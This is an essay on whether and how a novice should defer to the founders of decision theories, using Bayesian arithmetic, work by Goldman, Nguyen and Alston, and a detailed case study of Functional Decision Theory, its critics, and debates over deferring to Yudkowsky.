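$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\neg T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \neg T)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the novice starts with credence 0.5 in the theory, and that the founder would endorse it with probability 0.99 if it were correct and 0.95 if it weren't. Hearing the endorsement raises the novice's credence to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%. If the founder instead retracted the theory, the novice's credence would fall to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%. A retraction is much more informative, but the novice should expect one only 3% of the time.

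The figure of 0.95 matters most, and the novice can estimate it from how the founder behaves on smaller questions. Pettigrew, for example, partly withdrew the charge that E-Admissibility and Maximality undermine themselves, although it had helped the case for EU. Someone who gives up a useful argument may also be willing to give up the theory it supports. If the novice thought the probability that a founder would endorse a false theory was 0.6 instead of 0.95, the endorsement would raise the novice's credence in the theory from 50% to about 62%.

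This leaves out the evidence from how the founder came to have the theory. Able philosophers are presumably more likely to devise and publish a theory if it is correct. If they are twice as likely to, then learning that an able philosopher founded the theory should raise a credence of 50% to 67% before anyone asks the founder anything. But able philosophers founded the rival theories too, so this helps little in choosing between them. And a novice who first heard of REU as Buchak's theory may have already taken this evidence into account.

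Next, suppose the founder has students who agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. To see why, let $S$ be a student's endorsement. The founder's and the student's endorsements together multiply the novice's odds by

$$\frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(S \mid E, T)}{P(S \mid E, \neg T)}$$

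If the student is as likely to agree with the founder when the founder is wrong as when the founder is right, the second fraction is 1 and the student's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even of a student who agrees only 80% of the time, provided the rate is the same whether or not the theory is correct. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Real students are probably a little more likely to endorse their founder's theory if it is correct. Continuing the illustration, suppose that when the founder endorses the theory, each student independently endorses it with probability 0.9 if it is correct and 0.8 if it isn't. If ten students all agree with the founder, the novice's credence rises from 51% to about 77%. Suppose also that philosophers outside the school would each endorse the theory with probability 0.6 if it were correct and 0.3 if it weren't, whatever the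 founder thought. If two of them agree, the novice's credence rises from 51% to about 81%, more than it does when all ten students agree. A single student's rejection would lower it from 51% to about 34%.

The same caution applies to counting how many experts in the field hold a view. Most decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey favoured taking both boxes, but they may not have reached that view independently. Goldman points out that people who work in one field are very often influenced by the same third parties. A novice needs to know whether these philosophers would have noticed if their teachers were wrong. Someone who used to hold a rival theory, or who has published objections to the founder's arguments, is more likely to have noticed.

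Levy doubts that outsiders can tell reasonable trust from groupthink. Experts have to rely on one another constantly, and how much reliance is healthy varies even between parts of one discipline, so telling the two apart takes expertise. Levy concludes that Goldman's tests only let people extend the trust they already have to new sources. A novice who already trusts defenders of EU will probably see their agreement as independent judgement and the agreement of Buchak's supporters as loyalty. This is a serious limit, but it doesn't affect the basic calculation about the founder, because it takes no expertise in decision theory to see that people rarely disown their life's work.

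### Whether decision theory is a cognitive island

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen defines a cognitive island as a field where you need expertise to recognise an expert. Such a field is subtle, meaning that outsiders can't test whether work in it is good, and isolated, meaning that it has no links to another field whose work they can test. Car repair isn't subtle, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Particle physics is subtle but not isolated, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks that morality and aesthetics are probably islands, and that philosophy may be one.

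Mathematicians outside decision theory can check its proofs. Most novices can't tell a good proof from a bad one, but they can ask a mathematician who has no stake in the dispute, and they have reason to trust mathematicians because so much working technology depends on mathematics. Others, including opponents, can therefore expose a founder's faulty proof. Buchak and the critics can agree, for example, that a risk-averse follower of REU will sometimes refuse free evidence. They disagree about whether a rational person could do that, and the founder faces no comparable check on that question.

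Insurers and casinos do well by attending to averages, but their success doesn't favour EU over REU. If someone is offered 100 separate tosses of the earlier coin, each paying 3 on heads, and gets a sure 1 for each toss declined, declining them all brings 100. Taking them all has an expected utility of 150. The risk-weighted value with $r(p) = p^2$ is almost as high, about 142, because the wins and losses tend to even out. A follower of REU who considers the whole series will therefore take all the bets, as a follower of EU would. Practical success doesn't help with Newcomb's problem either, because CDT and EDT agree about ordinary bets.

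Decision theory, then, is at least close to being an island on claims about what is rational. Nguyen argues that people can still find experts on an island if they have some expertise of their own. If an adviser keeps producing arguments that you hadn't thought of and that, on reflection, strike you as better than yours, you have a reason to think the adviser understands the subject better than you do. A novice who has worked through a few problems in decision theory could come to trust a founder in this way.

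This method risks magnifying whatever errors a person starts with. A novice inclined to play safe may find that Buchak explains this inclination better than they could, and so trust Buchak about harder cases. A novice with the opposite inclination may come to trust Pettigrew in the same way. Nguyen calls the result a runaway personal echo chamber, and stresses that it can form without laziness or bad faith. The two novices also can't settle their disagreement by appealing to the best expert, since each will name a different one.

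A founder's record on theorems is not enough to judge their claims about rationality. Judging someone on one part of a subject by their record on another works if skill in the two parts goes together. Nguyen describes someone who knows that they are insensitive about race and relies on a friend's judgement there, because the friend's moral judgement is good wherever they can check it. But opponents in decision theory can all be excellent mathematicians. If two founders never make a mistake in a proof and contradict each other about what is rational, at least one of them is wrong about rationality, and we can't tell which from their proofs.

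### Scoring a theory by its own standard

A novice who has no neutral score might use the founder's. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) explains what is wrong with this by asking how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. We could check a large sample of beliefs that people formed by seeing or hearing and find that 97% are true, but we would have to use our senses to check. Alston calls this epistemic circularity, because we rely on the conclusion in practice whenever we gather a premise. The argument isn't circular in the usual logical sense, since the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

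Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. People may be justified in believing what they see, when they have no reason for doubt, without first showing that their eyes are reliable. If so, the premises are justified and can support the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade someone who really doubts the conclusion, because that person will also doubt the premises. A novice choosing between decision theories is in much the same position.

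Other philosophers think this kind of reasoning is faulty even when nobody needs persuading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who believes her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Nobody has challenged the gauge, but her reasoning is still faulty because she hasn't tested it.

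The same thing happens if a novice uses a theory to score its founder's advice. Suppose one adviser follows EU and another follows REU with $r(p) = p^2$, and each advises on ten separate choices between a sure 1 and a coin toss for 3. By REU's standard, the REU adviser is right all ten times and the EU adviser is wrong all ten times, while EU's standard reverses the results. Each adviser would get a perfect score under their own theory whether or not that theory was correct, so a perfect score shouldn't change the novice's credence at all. Pettigrew's test of self-recommendation also uses a theory's own standard, but it is a real test because a theory can fail it, as REU does.

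### Assessing the arguments directly

The best alternative to judging the founder is to judge the founder's arguments. A short personal note, *Epistemic deference*, repeats a slogan for this: arguments screen off authority. If $A$ is everything there is to know about the arguments on both sides, and $E$ is again the founder's endorsement, then

$$P(T \mid A, E) = P(T \mid A)$$

Someone who fully understood the reasoning behind the theory and its rivals would learn nothing more from hearing that the founder accepts it. They would not need to defer to the founder, so they would avoid the circularity of using the theory to decide whether to trust the founder about it.

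Decision theory suits this approach better than most technical subjects. Many of its arguments are small examples with a little arithmetic, such as the coin toss and Allais's two choices, and a patient novice can work through them without special training. After that, the novice often has only to judge a simple case, and may be able to do so as well as anyone.

The equation holds only for someone who can assess all of $A$, and most novices can't. The note's suggestion is to examine a random part of a person's arguments closely, but this can easily miss a mistake. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, one of which is bad. A novice who checks five steps at random has a 25% chance of picking the bad one, and only a 12.5% chance of finding the mistake if they would recognise it half the time. Spot-checking is a good way to learn whether a founder is generally careful, but a careful argument with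 one bad step can still have a false conclusion. A novice who can't tell good steps from bad has to rely on someone else's assessment, and then needs a reason to trust that person.

### Examining reasoning with reasoning

Even a novice who assesses the arguments alone uses some standard, and may wonder whether that standard is any good. Yudkowsky, one of FDT's founders, has discussed this problem for reasoning in general. Asked why the sun will rise tomorrow, Yudkowsky appeals to past sunrises, then to the principle that the simplest theory that fits the facts is probably right, and then to the past success of that principle. At this point the explanation becomes circular.

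Yudkowsky accepts the loop and goes on questioning. He thinks people should examine their principles with the best reasoning they have, because there is nothing else to examine them with. Someone who leaves the question to a computer program still uses their own mind to decide to trust it. If a principle fails, people should change it and re-examine everything with the improved version. People who lose their religion often do this. They don't need to become neutral before they notice that their prayers go unanswered or that a doctrine makes no sense on its own terms.

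On this view, a novice may use a decision theory to judge its founder, as long as the theory is open to revision. That seems right but incomplete.

But a closed school could say the same. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* defines an echo chamber as a social structure that excludes and discredits outside voices. Such a school might urge its members to question everything, but teach them methods of questioning that always lead back to the founder. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. They defend this rule, which always fails, by saying that it has never worked before. Yudkowsky also admits that people attached to a circular argument will insist that the loop is harmless.

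Yudkowsky proposes asking for a plausible account of how a belief came to match the world. A sheet of paper might state that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams, but nothing connects those claims to helium. Human brains are different, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that were hopeless at prediction. A novice can ask a school for a similar account, and can also check whether its members read their critics and have ever given up a principle under criticism. These checks would expose many closed schools, but not an honest school whose members all started with the same mistaken intuition.

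Such an account is also hard to give for judgements about rational choice. If natural selection shaped people's reactions to problems like Newcomb's, it presumably favoured reactions that brought in more resources, but causal decision theorists deny that bringing in more resources makes a choice rational. Yudkowsky says that the point of examining one's own reasoning is to win. That is a good standard when everyone agrees on what winning is, but in Newcomb's problem, a novice who adopts it and counts the million as a win has already sided with FDT's founders against the defenders of CDT.

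## Functional decision theory and its founders as a test case

FDT has many followers on LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on it, but hardly any among academic decision theorists. A novice interested in it will soon meet two groups of clever people who have thought about Newcomb's problem for years and disagree about what to do in it.

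Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT and submitted a paper on it to a philosophy journal. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he asked for major revisions. The paper had already been revised once, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published his objections, which referees seldom do, to explain why FDT has trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy. MacAskill added further objections in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), after the researcher Carl Shulman suggested a quick attempt to understand the disagreement. Until then, academic decision theorists had said very little about FDT in public.

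### The founders' case

Philosophers already knew before 2017 that someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem earns more over the two problems than a follower of CDT or EDT. But Gibbard and Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent can't consistently make both choices. In each problem, something beyond the agent's control settles whether there is a million, and the agent then chooses whether to take a sure thousand.

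Yudkowsky and Soares reply by offering a follower of CDT two binding promises. One is to take a single box, made before the prediction. The other is not to smoke, made before any cancer spreads. The agent will eagerly accept the first because it makes the million far more likely, and refuse the second because it does nothing about the cancer. So the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. Under FDT, the agent gets the benefit of the first promise without having to make it.

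A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes, because the promise is useful only if it comes before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to answer the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. They admit that a predictor could do this, for example by rewarding people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But nobody would adopt that rule, because it gives bad answers almost everywhere else. They also argue that Newcomb's predictor is fair because it responds to what people choose and not to how they reach the choice, so anyone who predictably takes one box will get the million, whatever their theory.

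### Two ways to keep score

The disagreement about success is easiest to see when both boxes are transparent. In Schwarz's version, the left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the participant would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| | Right box is full | Right box is empty | Average for all such people |
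|---|---|---|---|
| People who take only the right box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| People who take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

FDT recommends taking only the right-hand box, even for someone who can see that it's empty. CDT recommends taking both, and so does EDT in this case, because the participants can already see the money and learn nothing more about it from their choice.

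Both sides accept the figures. Whether they see a full box or an empty one, people who take one box get $1,000 less than people who take two, but they are $979,000 richer on average because they nearly always see a full box. Supporters of FDT judge by the last column. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, and *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about a causal decision theorist, cites discussions of it going back to 1981. Critics of FDT judge by the first two columns because the box is already full or empty when anyone chooses.

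When a reader defended the last column, Schwarz agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. Schwarz would still judge a theory by its results across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but admitted having no proof that this test is better. In another case, a scandal will ruin you unless you pay a reliable blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, but again concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

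Abram Demski defended the last column in a comment on MacAskill's critique. Demski holds that anyone who describes a decision problem should also say how people come to be in it. We can then rate a policy by its expected utility before the person has seen anything. MacAskill objects that people should act on what they now know. If you used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, you should have hummus. Demski agrees about the sandwiches, since the best policy in advance is to eat whichever you turn out to like. But with transparent boxes, the best policy in advance differs from the best act on the spot, and Demski simply judges by the policy.

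Some academic philosophers also judge a theory by how well its followers do, so this standard isn't unique to LessWrong. David Gauthier used it in 1986, and Schwarz complained that the FDT paper didn't mention Gauthier. But few academics have used the standard to defend FDT.

### The bomb and the miserable parent

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only because it predicted that you would take Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. Under CDT and EDT, you should take Right and pay the $100, while under FDT you should take Left, even though the bomb will kill you.

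MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must tell people to take the best option when they know exactly what each one will bring. FDT doesn't, but Demski's test helps explain why this doesn't trouble its supporters. A policy of taking Right costs you $100 for certain, while a policy of taking Left kills you with a probability of $10^{-24}$, so Left is the better policy if you value your life at less than $10^{26}$ dollars. This is a good argument for committing to Left before the prediction, but it is much harder to accept as advice to someone looking at the bomb.

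Another commenter pointed out that the case leaves out what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees no bomb, you can plan to take Left if it's empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. The predictor will then expect you to take Left, and you will be safe even if the prediction is wrong. Under updateless decision theory, you would follow this plan and take Right when you see the bomb. The objection therefore works only if the simulated person also sees a bomb.

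Schwarz describes a case where followers of FDT seem to do worse even on average. You are deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make you miserable, and you believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to you, a miserable one 4 and never existing 0. Suppose also that you would have had a 10% chance of existing if FDT had advised against children. Under FDT, having a child is worth 4 and not having one is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so you have the child and get 4. A follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and gets 10.

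Heighn, who defended FDT in a long exchange of LessWrong posts, called this comparison unfair because the father follows FDT whatever the child does. The objection has some merit, because if fathers instead shared their children's theory, causal decision theorists would mostly have stayed childless, and few of their children would exist to benefit. But Schwarz doubts that anyone has a definition of a fair problem that doesn't already favour FDT. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since the payoff depends on a box whose contents the agent can't affect.

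### What FDT recommends

FDT's recommendations aren't always clear. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT seems to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggests that supporters could accept this. MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

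There may also be no fact about which procedure a physical system is running. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator whose display has a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It works out the sum and then negates it if the minus sign means the same there as here, but it does exactly what ours does if the sign means the opposite. One defender of FDT answers that the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and thinks David Chalmers's work on computation can make this precise. MacAskill expects most such accounts to imply that a physical process runs many algorithms at once. Imagining a different output from your algorithm might then mean imagining a different US economy, if part of the economy happened to have the same structure as the algorithm.

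Demski says that FDT's vagueness was partly deliberate, because the theory was meant to cover a family of theories, and that updateless decision theory is more exact. That is a fair defence of the research, but the vagueness makes it harder for a novice to know what they would be accepting on the founders' word.

MacAskill also suspects that the two camps are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are meant as standards for which acts are right, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which procedure it would be best to have. In chess, checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows sound rules of thumb. A causal decision theorist can also ask which procedure is best, and MacAskill prefers to judge both acts and characters by what they cause. The best procedure also depends on the world, since parents in a country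 that burned FDT's followers at the stake should not want their daughter to follow it.

Schwarz adds that an engineer could build an agent that resists blackmail without using FDT, by making one that follows CDT but is too proud to pay. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

### Which experts count

In November 2019, someone asked Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, why academics were so sceptical of the institute's decision theory. Shlegeris admitted to being in the awkward position of disagreeing with the most obvious class of experts, but had read Schwarz and MacAskill and believed that they had missed some of the reasons for FDT. Shlegeris felt more comfortable disagreeing with experts after understanding their arguments and finding particular mistakes in them, but wasn't sure that this was the right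 policy. Shlegeris also accepted Schwarz's complaint that the FDT paper neglected earlier work.

This is a reasonable way to disagree with experts, and more candid than most. But Shlegeris gave two further reasons that a novice should treat with more caution. One was that philosophers often do badly on the questions Shlegeris cares about. The other was that they disagree with Shlegeris about basic matters, such as how far intuitions from mathematics should guide philosophy. If those intuitions are what make FDT attractive, then trusting philosophers less for lacking them comes close to trusting them less for rejecting FDT. A LessWrong commenter once went further and cited philosophers' preference for taking two boxes as a reason to discount their opinions about free will.

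Critics have appealed to the experts more directly. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), omnizoid argued that people who disagree with 99.9% of those who seriously study a subject should conclude that their own reasoning has gone wrong. The same writer, now blogging as Bentham's Bulldog, claimed in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. An earlier version of the post made an exception for Ben Levinstein, but he doesn't accept the theory either. Levinstein wrote a paper on FDT with Soares and is one of the philosophers who defined deference as handing over decisions.

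Some readers replied to omnizoid that the field is too small for its consensus to mean much, and asked why MacAskill should count as more of an expert than Soares. MacAskill himself says he isn't much of a decision theorist. In 2026, another reader answered that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and research organisations, and that a good number of them accept some form of FDT. FDT has almost no expert support if only academics count as experts, but opinion is divided once researchers outside universities are included.

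Surveys don't settle this, because they cover Newcomb's problem and not FDT, and people who favour one box may follow EDT. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a large majority of decision theorists favoured two boxes, and the majority was about the same among the 22 who worked in departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey. Many philosophers have no settled view. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of those who answered gave a response other than one box or two boxes, and another 714 people skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough.

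People with more training in philosophy seem more likely to favour taking two boxes. Philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 survey favoured one box by 18% to 16%, while academic staff favoured two by 31% to 21%. Bentham's Bulldog makes the related claim that FDT appeals to beginners but loses its appeal under scrutiny. But the survey figures would look the same if studying the problem changed nobody's mind and people who liked two boxes were more likely to stay in philosophy.

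The academic rejection of FDT is still some evidence against it. Philosophers have a strong incentive to defend an original theory if they can, and they don't depend on its founders for their views. Suppose they would reject FDT with probability 0.9 if it were false and 0.45 if it were correct, because correct theories also take time to win people over. Their rejection would then lower a 50% credence in FDT to 33%. The evidence would be stronger if more of them had published their reasons. The two most cited critiques are both online posts, and MacAskill apologises for the sloppiness of his.

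### Deferring to Yudkowsky

A larger debate about deferring to Yudkowsky mostly concerns forecasts about AI. In a 2022 post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI no more weight than those of other established researchers. Garfinkel cited a series of dramatic and overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky, including an early one that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel described these examples as cherry-picked at the time and later conceded that the post hadn't done enough to support its conclusion.

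Some of Garfinkel's points apply to the founder of any theory. Being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it's true. Founders may be attached to their ideas, and may have been early only because they were too confident. People who accepted an idea after first dismissing it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel would still give pioneers somewhat more weight than others, all else being equal.

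Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that people who work on new questions will have mixed records, and that original ideas matter more than well-calibrated numbers. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the claims behind some project and Ngo is 10% confident. If Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and gives it 30% of the weight, he gets (0.3 × 0.45) + (0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.2. This is only twice his own figure, a difference that would rarely change a funding decision. A critic answered that some estimates differ by much more. For someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone, preventing other causes of extinction is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be.

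In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) recommends deferring to people's advice about what to do rather than to their credences. This would remove much of the dispute over FDT. Before the prediction is made in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist will also advise becoming someone who takes one box, and several defenders of CDT say they wouldn't build an AI that always followed CDT. The advice still conflicts after the prediction, when CDT recommends taking both boxes and FDT recommends taking one.

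Ngo also noticed the circularity. Working out how much to defer to Yudkowsky seemed to require a theory of ideal cooperative decision-making, and Yudkowsky was probably the person Ngo trusted most on that subject. Ngo joked that we should therefore defer to Yudkowsky about how to defer to him.

The debate resumed on LessWrong in 2025, and this time it touched on decision theory. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, argued that people can't avoid deferring but should say when they do. When people asked in 2016 why Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, Benson-Tilsen gave a long argument about understanding the possible designs of agents, but now wishes the answer had been that Yudkowsky was working on it and it seemed interesting. This example is about choosing a research topic, not whether FDT is correct, but it matters to a novice who is counting supporters,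 because several people who each give their own argument look independent even if the same person led them all to the subject.

In the same exchange, Wei Dai asked why people had deferred to Yudkowsky at all on strategy for reducing AI risk, where Dai had noticed what seemed like obvious mistakes at the time. Benson-Tilsen replied that the post was itself a complaint about deference.

### A founder with doubts

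Dai also founded updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, and is far less confident about it than a novice might expect. Dai has mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to how philosophy makes progress. Looking back, Dai listed remaining problems with the theory and knew of no definitive solution to any of them. One is how to define what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output. Another is that an AI might be able to treat the link between its own choices and other agents' as a mathematical problem, but humans can't inspect their own reasoning in that way. Dai thinks updateless decision theory shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever, and that MIRI may have given the wrong impression of FDT.

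A novice can give Dai's doubts more weight than another founder's confidence, because Dai had every reason to play the problems down. The doubts don't amount to a retraction, though, and they don't support CDT. Everyone agrees that FDT lacks an account of what would follow if the decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an open problem, and Schwarz and MacAskill make it a central objection. A novice can therefore accept that FDT is unfinished without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

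### What a novice should do about FDT

A novice who judges the founders from outside ends up with a fairly low credence in FDT as an account of rational choice, because the founders' endorsement adds little, the academics' rejection is some evidence against the theory, and its own supporters say it is incomplete. But the novice can't work out from this whether to take one box or both in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

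Whether each theory recommends itself depends on when the novice asks. With the payoffs in the table, a novice who follows CDT should pay up to $979,000 before the prediction to become someone who takes one box. After the prediction, CDT recommends keeping CDT. Before the prediction, the same novice would appoint a follower of FDT to choose for them, but once the boxes are in view, they would pay almost $1,000 to keep that person from choosing. They would also pay to avoid such a proxy in Retro Blackmail.

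A novice who wants to stop the regress can often leave the matter undecided. FDT and CDT recommend the same choice whenever that choice is linked only to the things it causes, as in most of ordinary life. In the remaining cases, the novice needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, and the available rules differ sharply. Suppose the novice has 10% credence in FDT and 90% in CDT. Under My Favourite Theory, they take both transparent boxes. If they instead average the theories, weighted by credence, they should take one box as long as their credence in FDT is above about 0.1%, because taking one box is better by $979,000 under FDT and worse by only $1,000 under CDT.

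In Bomb, averaging favours CDT instead, because only $100 is at stake under FDT but a life is under CDT. If the novice values their life at $10 million, they should pay the $100 unless they are more than 99.999% confident in FDT. So this novice should refuse the bomb whether they average the theories or follow the more probable one, although the two rules give opposite advice about the transparent boxes.
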